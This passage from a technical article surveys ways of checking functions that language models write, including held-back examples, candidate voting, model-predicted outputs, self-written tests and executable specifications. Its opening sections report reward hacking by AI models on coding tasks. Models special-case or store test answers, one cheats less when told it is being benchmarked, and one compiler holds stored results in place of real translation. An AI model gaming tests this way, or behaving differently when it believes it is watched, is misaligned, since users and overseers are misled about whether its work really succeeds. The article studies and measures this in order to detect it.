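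The rates for some later models are lower, but still substantial. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems with no special instruction and 20.0% when told not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. All four percentages could come from as few as 40 attempts each. If so, the two models differed by only three attempts when given no special instruction.

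Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports how often models were rewarded for cheating during training. Another model looked for attempts in which the model being trained had tried to get solutions or hidden tests from outside the materials it was given, and judged whether this had earned a reward. On a large group of coding tasks, rewarded cheating occurred in 0.12% to 0.44% of attempts by the earlier models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and in about 0.06% of attempts by Mythos 5.1.

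These figures don't measure special-casing, because a model that copies answers from tests included in the task hasn't looked outside the task. The rate of attempted cheating was also far higher, at roughly 20% to 28% on the tasks Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent earlier models. The models aren't fully comparable either, because each trained on a different mix of tasks.

The same card shows that flawed rewards can go unnoticed in a commercial training run. Anthropic audited the tasks it used to train models to operate a computer and found that about half encouraged reward hacking or made it possible. The company removed those tasks from future runs until it could improve them.

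External measurements suggest further improvement in the newest models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a low rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 in which peralice gave models a single task with an obvious improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

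### Features that work alone but fail together

When a task can't be passed honestly, a pass reveals hacking. On ordinary tasks, researchers can compare scores on visible and hidden tests, but the difference also includes honest mistakes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The researchers' own solutions ranged from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines.

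Each visible test exercises one feature, while the hidden tests combine several. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test might require all three in one query. The description asks for such combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets. The *reward hacking gap* is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

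The study covered GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Each model revised its program repeatedly while running the visible tests. Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on these tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. Weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores. Even Claude Opus 4.6, one of the stronger models, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the system chose which version to revise.

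Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' solution, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

Four programs show how differently a gap can arise:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
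|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that stores answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C Compiler, developed with other tests | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run. The first program in the table contained 2,900 lines of stored results for the visible test programs and did no translation. Earlier in the same run, the model had written a real compiler, but the system chose the version with the higher visible score. Selecting programs by their visible scores can therefore favour stored answers even without further training of the model.

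The database's features worked separately and it contained no stored answers, but its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues found that such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits, although they call any positive gap reward hacking.

That label is too broad, because combining features is also harder than implementing them one at a time. If each feature passes its visible test but has an independent 10% chance of failing when combined with others, a hidden test that uses five features passes 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates would then be 41 points, even if none of the code was written just to pass the visible tests.

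The last compiler in the table gives more direct evidence of this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision using a different set of tests, so it could not have overfitted SpecBench's visible tests. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The tests used to develop it contained only valid ones. A small gap can also be misleading, since a program that fails every test in both sets has a gap of zero.

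Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests that combined features to the visible set. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, though it had only 11 hidden tests, so each was worth about nine points. The C compiler's gap rose by 25 points, and on several tasks the gap hardly changed. Missing tests seem to explain some failures, but others persist because the model can't make the features work together.

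### Rewarding success on hidden tests

Training on tests can also improve how well repairs hold up on unseen inputs. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained two Llama 3.1 models on about 12,700 contest problems. Each model had up to three attempts at a problem, and saw any public test failures before trying again. The final program earned a reward of +1 if it passed all the public and private tests and −1 if it failed any. The model never saw the private tests, so it could not earn the reward with a program that only stored the public answers.

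The researchers then used 165 new contest problems and HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval. On HumanEval+, they used the original tests for feedback and included the added tests when judging the final program. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by repair and by writing three programs independently and submitting one.

| Model | Contest, fresh programs | Contest, repair | HumanEval+, fresh programs | HumanEval+, repair |
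|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 11.8% | 10.5% | 65.3% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 9.7% | 16.0% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before | 26.2% | 27.4% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after | 30.3% | 40.1% | 78.6% | 80.4% |

Before training, repair was slightly worse than resampling for the smaller model and slightly better for the larger one. After training, repair was better for both models on both benchmarks, most clearly on contest problems. On MBPP+, the enlarged version of MBPP, training raised the scores with repair by two to three points. These gains can't come from storing the visible answers, because the final programs also had to pass tests the model hadn't seen.

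The trained models also used the failure reports. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the reports with ones from an unrelated problem, the models repaired far fewer programs. The original models had often returned the same program despite the report, while the trained ones made larger changes.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from including private tests in the reward. Measuring that would require training the same models with a reward based only on the public tests. The results do show that a model can learn from failures on public tests without learning to special-case those tests, at least when the reward also depends on private tests.

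## Checks that go beyond the examples supplied

Few users can retrain a model, but anyone can check a function further after it passes the examples. How much a further check helps depends largely on what information it adds beyond what the user has already given. Some of the checks below add another correct output or a rule that every output must satisfy. Others add a model's guess, or only compare programs with one another.

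### Holding examples back

A user can keep one or more examples out of the prompt and the repair loop, then run the finished function on them. Ahmed and colleagues used hidden tests in a similar way to judge repaired patches.

A held-back example contains a correct output that the model has not seen, but passing one is weak evidence that a function is correct. If the user picks the examples at random, a function that is wrong on 20% of inputs passes one held-back example 80% of the time and two 64% of the time. It takes 14 examples to bring the chance of passing them all below 5%. Suppose half of all repaired functions are correct and the rest are each wrong on 20% of inputs. Passing one held-back example then raises the chance that a function is correct from 50% to 56%, and passing two raises it to 61%.

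Holding back an example leaves the repair loop with fewer to work with. If this lowers the share of correct repairs from 50% to 45%, a repair that then passes the hidden example may have only a 51% chance of being correct. Some loss is likely, since Smith and colleagues found that repairs did better on hidden tests when they had to pass more of the visible ones. The loss can be severe when each example covers a different case. In the median task, med(8, 5, 2) = 5 was the only example that the original function failed. If the user holds it back, the loop accepts the original function without any repair. The held-back example then exposes the fault, but the loop can't use that failure unless the user reveals it.

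Someone with 200 recorded inputs and outputs can hold back half of them to test the repaired code, but with only five examples it may be better to use all five for repair and write a sixth afterwards. That means working out one more correct output, but it leaves the repair loop with every original example.

A held-back example is fully reliable only once, so the user needs a new one after a failure. If the user shows the failure to the model, the example becomes visible, and the next function may special-case it. Reuse weakens the check even if the user reveals nothing and just asks for another function. If the model writes three functions in turn, each wrong on its own random 20% of inputs, the chance that at least one passes the same held-back example is over 99%.

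The held-back example also has to test something the visible examples don't. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a thesis on training models to repair code, reports that an example in the problem description exactly matched a hidden test in 89 of 1,951 training problems, and that many other examples were equivalent to hidden tests. Code that stored the visible answers could pass such tests.

### Letting candidates vote

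New inputs are much easier to obtain than new outputs. The user may have a whole column of them, or a program can generate them. Running several candidate functions on these inputs shows where they disagree. For 5, 8, 2, the median repair that corrected only one branch returns 2, while a function that sorts the numbers returns 5. At least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The user could settle this by supplying the correct output. Several systems instead choose the answer that most candidates agree on.

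An early example is CodeT, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, built around a model that writes both functions and tests. The system works as follows:

1. The model writes many functions and, separately, many tests with expected outputs.
2. CodeT runs every function on every test, and groups the functions that pass exactly the same tests.
3. Each group's score is the number of functions in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass.
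4. CodeT returns a function from the group with the highest score.

Suppose the task is to square a number. Two functions pass the same three tests, so their group scores 6. A third function passes four tests but is alone in its group, so it scores 4. CodeT chooses one of the first two, even though the third passes more tests.

CodeT assumes that the model's functions and tests are independent samples and that wrong functions rarely make the same mistake. When OpenAI's code-davinci-002 generated 100 functions per HumanEval task, CodeT raised pass@1 from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping functions by their outputs alone, as AlphaCode does, gave 55.1%.

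Wrong functions sometimes agree with each other. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, a weaker model had written a correct function, but CodeT's top group was a wrong one. One task asked for a list to be sorted in ascending or descending order depending on "sum( first index value, last index value)". Four functions added up the whole list, and CodeT ranked them above the three that correctly added only the first and last values.

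*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares CodeT with a method that needs no model-written tests. The method first discards candidates that fail the public examples. It then uses *symbolic execution*, which treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for values that make two programs behave differently. If the search finds none within its time limit, the method puts both programs in the same group. Finally, it returns a program from the largest group.

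In one contest problem, all ten candidates passed the public examples. The search then found an input, the list [0, 0, −1], for which one program returned 0 and another returned 1. It eventually sorted the candidates into four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

The table gives average accuracy for seven models with ten candidates per problem. The second and fourth rows are averages of the published scores for each model.

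| How the system chooses | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Largest group, after filtering by public examples | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| A perfect choice | 87.3% | 70.4% |

Much of the gain came from the examples. Without the filter, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, to about the same level as CodeT. Cases in which most of the largest group was wrong rose from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench. Even one or two correct outputs can rule out a common mistake that voting would have selected.

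Voting can also take little compute once the candidates exist. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate inputs by *fuzzing* (altering inputs automatically to reach more of the code) and choose a candidate without calling the model again. But voting shows only which behaviour the model produces most often, so it provides no new information about what the user wants.

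### Having a model predict the output

A model can also help settle disagreements between programs by judging their outputs. In *S\**, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a system that starts with 16 programs and gives each up to two rounds of repair on the public examples. It groups the programs by their outputs on model-written inputs. For each pair of groups, the system takes one program from each, and a model writes inputs meant to make their outputs differ. The system runs both programs on these inputs, and the model uses the results to pick the better one. The final program comes from the group that wins the most comparisons.

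To isolate the effect of selection, Li and his coauthors tried four ways of choosing among eight repaired programs on LiveCodeBench. Picking any program that passed the public examples gave an average accuracy of 53.8% over four models. Having a model compare the code gave 55.6%, and using inputs designed to separate the programs gave 57.5%. The paper reports 53.1% for model-written tests and concludes that these tests don't help, but the four scores behind that figure average 55.3%. Each experiment ran only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

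Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, tackle a situation common in spreadsheets, where the user already has all the inputs and has filled in only one or two outputs. *Transduction* means predicting the outputs for those particular inputs, without necessarily finding a rule that works on every input. Their system, SYNTRA, follows these steps:

1. A model writes many programs, and SYNTRA keeps those that fit the examples.
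2. SYNTRA runs them on all the available inputs and merges programs that give identical outputs.
3. For each input, it works out how many of the remaining possibilities an answer would eliminate in the worst case. It picks the input for which this number is highest.
4. A second model sees that input and the candidate outputs, and predicts which output is correct.
5. SYNTRA eliminates everything that disagrees with the prediction, and repeats from step 3 until one possibility is left.

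The earlier three-integer example had four candidate rules: "increasing", "first two add up to no more than the third", "third is the sum of the first two" and "first is 1". On 2, 2, 4, two rules return true and two return false, so either answer eliminates two. On 1, 2, 5, three return true and one returns false, so in the worst case an answer eliminates only one. SYNTRA therefore starts with 2, 2, 4. If the model correctly predicts true, "first two add up to no more than the third" and "third is the sum of the first two" remain. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm stopped after one answer, but SYNTRA then queries 1, 2, 5. The correct answer, false, leaves only the target function, "third is the sum of the first two".

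Lee and colleagues tested SYNTRA on text transformations and on Python tasks from MBPP+. GPT-4o mini wrote the programs and GPT-4.1 predicted the outputs. Each task came with one example, plus four more inputs if it was a text task or ten more if it was a Python task. The table covers only tasks with both correct and incorrect candidate programs. A task counted as solved if every output was correct.

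| Method | Text tasks solved | Python tasks solved | Predictions, text | Predictions, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random program that fits the example | 66.6% | 70.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Model predicts every output, no program | 85.7% | 59.7% | 476 | 1,490 |
| SYNTRA, random disputed inputs | 93.3% | 84.6% | 144 | 198 |
| SYNTRA, best inputs | 93.3% | 85.9% | 131 | 164 |

Combining programs with predictions worked better than using either alone. The model had to answer only one or two questions per task, choosing from a short list. Choosing the best input mostly reduced the number of questions, as in Chan and Cotterell's experiment.

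Across all the tasks, including those with no correct candidate, SYNTRA raised accuracy from 72.7% to 82.5% on text and from 64.8% to 72.4% on Python. If a prediction is wrong, SYNTRA discards the correct program and never reconsiders it. When the weaker GPT-4o mini made the predictions, accuracy on the Python tasks in the table was 73.2%, barely better than picking a program at random.

### Tests written by the model

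A model can also write complete tests, inventing each input and predicting its output without seeing any candidate outputs. Using these tests in a repair loop is riskier than using them to choose among finished functions, because a wrong test can lead the model to damage correct code.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write ten tests for each task and then repair their own functions. On HumanEval, 89.8% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were correct, and all ten were correct on 59.1% of tasks. If errors had been equally likely in every test and independent of each other, all ten would have been correct on about 34% of tasks (0.898¹⁰), so the errors were concentrated in certain tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B did worst of the four models, with all ten correct on 44.5% of tasks.

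These errors caused many false alarms. GPT-4o's first function failed at least one of the model's own tests on 43.3% of HumanEval tasks. In more than three quarters of those cases, the function was correct and the test was wrong.

The next table shows the percentage of HumanEval+ tasks solved before and after one round of repair. In the last column, the model received an execution trace but no expected outputs or verdicts.

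| Model | Before repair | Pass or fail only | Failing tests shown | Trace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 87.2% | 84.1% | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 88.4% | 81.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 65.2% | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 82.3% |

Showing the failing tests made results worse in every case. One task asked for the position of the last list element that is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o wrote a correct function but also a test that expected 1 where the right answer was 4, and it then changed the function to pass the test. Traces avoid this problem because they contain no predicted outputs, but their gains were small and Llama still did worse.

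Repair against self-written tests worked better on harder problems. On medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o improved from 33.1% to 41.1% when it learned only whether its code had passed, and to 36.0% when it saw the failing tests. Most first attempts at these problems were wrong, so a failed test was much more likely to mean the code was wrong. On the hard problems, about 94% of the functions that failed GPT-4o's tests were wrong, but repair rarely fixed them, and GPT-4o's success rate rose only from 6.0% to 8.6% at best.

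All four models date from 2024. Newer models probably write tests with fewer mistakes, but self-written tests still made repair worse on average in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

Some systems also try to correct the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes one that discards tests on which the candidate functions disagree, using CodeT's method in reverse. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), when code fails a test, the model can revise either the code or the test. This can keep a wrong test from ruling out correct code, but it also lets the model change a correct test to match faulty code. A user's own examples can limit this risk if the model can't edit them.

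### Writing the tests before the code

A model that wrote the faulty median function might work out the expected output for 8, 5, 2 by following its own code and get 2. The test would then contain the wrong answer, and the faulty function would pass it.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. They collected faulty functions that five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had written for HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. They left out functions that failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the hardest-to-detect fault for each task. The models then wrote tests, and a fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty function and passed on the reference solution.

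Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written later in the same conversation as the faulty code. All five models showed this drop. Asking the models to reason step by step or verify their tests did not remove the disadvantage of having seen the code.

There were at least as many tests written after the code, and they ran about as many lines. They often used an input that triggered the fault but an expected output that failed to expose it. Giving the models the description as well as the code made little difference, which suggests that they relied mainly on the code once they could see it.

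Having the model write tests before the code, or in a separate conversation, is therefore an easy improvement. The tests still aren't fully independent, because the same model may misread the description twice. Even in the better condition, the tests missed 75% of these deliberately difficult faults.

### Properties and executable specifications

A user who can't give the output for a new input may still know something that must be true of that output. For example, a sorting function's output must be in order and contain the same items as its input. Such a rule, called a *property*, applies to every input, so a computer can check it on thousands of inputs without anyone working out the correct outputs.

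The median of three numbers has two obvious properties. It must be one of the three, and reordering them must not change it. The table shows whether each property holds for the four wrong repairs from the earlier example and for a fifth function, which removes repeated numbers before taking the middle one (or the larger if only two are left). All five functions pass the user's three examples.

| Function | Output is one of the inputs | Order doesn't matter |
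|---|---|---|
| Special-cases 8, 5, 2 | pass | fail |
| Corrects one branch only | pass | fail |
| Returns the average | fail | pass |
| Corrects one order and breaks another | pass | fail |
| Removes repeats first | pass | pass |

Each of the four original repairs fails at least one of the two properties. The fifth function satisfies both, yet it returns 8 for 3, 3, 8, where the median is 3. The median has both properties, but so do other functions, such as the maximum.

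A stronger condition determines the median completely. At least two of the three inputs must be less than or equal to it, and at least two must be greater than or equal to it:

```
def postcondition(a, b, c, result):
    inputs = (a, b, c)
    assert sum(x <= result for x in inputs) >= 2
    assert sum(x >= result for x in inputs) >= 2
```

This is a *postcondition*, a check on a function's result. A *precondition* checks whether the inputs are allowed. Together they form an *executable specification*. The postcondition above rejects 8 as the median of 3, 3, 8, because only one input is at least 8.

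Even a complete specification catches a fault only if the code is tested on inputs that reveal it. If the numbers are integers from 0 to 20, the function that removes repeats is wrong on 6.8% of all triples, so 100 random triples would expose the fault more than 99.9% of the time. If the numbers have many decimal places, random triples will almost never contain a repeat.

A user who can't program would probably need a model to write the code for such a check. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models do this. For each of 2,347 self-contained programming problems, the model read the description and wrote a precondition and a postcondition. The researchers ran these on an average of 98 cases that a correct specification should accept and 117 that it should reject.

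| Model | Accepts every valid case | Rejects every invalid case | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 81.9% | 61.6% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 54.6% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3% | 38.2% | 29.7% |

GPT-5 mini had the best overall result. Most specifications that failed were too loose, so they would accept some wrong outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct solution to 91.3% of the same problems, more than twice the share for which it wrote a correct specification. One mistake among more than 200 cases counts as failure, but with partial credit GPT-5 mini scored 86.8%. Many of the mistakes were about which inputs to allow, and these matter less to a user who is checking outputs on inputs known to be valid.

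A loose specification can still expose some faults, but one that is too strict rejects correct code. In one problem, the function had to replace every period in an internet address with "[.]". The model solved it correctly, but its postcondition required the result to contain no periods, so no correct answer could pass. Another line of the postcondition recalculated the answer with the same expression as the function, so any mistake in that expression would also have been in the check.

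Ranking candidate solutions by specifications modestly raised pass@1, from 59.4% to 62.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 71.2% to 73.9% for Qwen3-32B. For problems in whole repositories, the best model wrote a correct specification only 20.2% of the time, partly because the checks also had to connect to existing code.

These figures are for specifications that no user had reviewed. A model could instead propose a property in words, such as "the result is always one of the three numbers", and ask the user to confirm it. One correct reply would give the model information about every input.

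### Preferring simple code and rejecting stored answers

Special-casing is often visible in the code, so a system can look for it without running the program. It can prefer shorter programs or reject any that contain values from the examples. Both rules catch the median function that begins with `if (a, b, c) == (8, 5, 2): return 5`.

Neither rule helps much when the code follows a plausible but wrong method. `return (a + b + c) / 3` contains no example values and is shorter than the correct `return sorted((a, b, c))[1]`, so a preference for short code would select the wrong one. The repair that corrected a single branch also contains no example values. Preferring the smallest change to the old function doesn't solve the problem either, as Smith and colleagues found with GenProg's repairs.

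Rejecting code that contains values from the examples can also eliminate correct code. Suppose the pass mark in an exam is 50, and the user gives the examples f(49) = fail and f(50) = pass. The correct function contains the number 50, so the rule rejects it. These are good examples because they lie on either side of the boundary, which means the rule works worst when the user has chosen examples well. The rule can also reject correct functions that are themselves tables, such as one that converts country names to telephone codes.

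A match is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate. The system can try a nearby input, as TestJack does. A function that gives a pass to a student with 50 but a fail to one with 51 has probably stored an answer. The user may still need to confirm the output for the nearby input, because similar inputs also give different results on either side of a real boundary.

The table compares the cost of each check, the information it adds and the errors it can still miss or cause.

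| Check | Cost | New information about the wanted output | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back example | One example fewer for repair, or one more to write | One correct output | Functions that are rarely wrong usually pass |
| Voting among candidates | Many candidates and runs | None | A common mistake wins |
| Model predicts disputed outputs | Many candidates and a few predictions | A model's guess for selected inputs | A wrong guess eliminates the correct function |
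| Model-written tests | A few model calls | A model's guess for inputs it invents | Wrong tests damage correct code, or repeat its mistakes |
| Property confirmed by the user | One reply and many runs | A condition on every output | Some wrong outputs satisfy the condition |
| Model-written specification | A model call and many runs | A model's guess at such a condition | Often too loose, sometimes rejects correct code |
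| Simplicity or stored-value check | Almost nothing | None | Misses plausible wrong rules and can reject legitimate constants |
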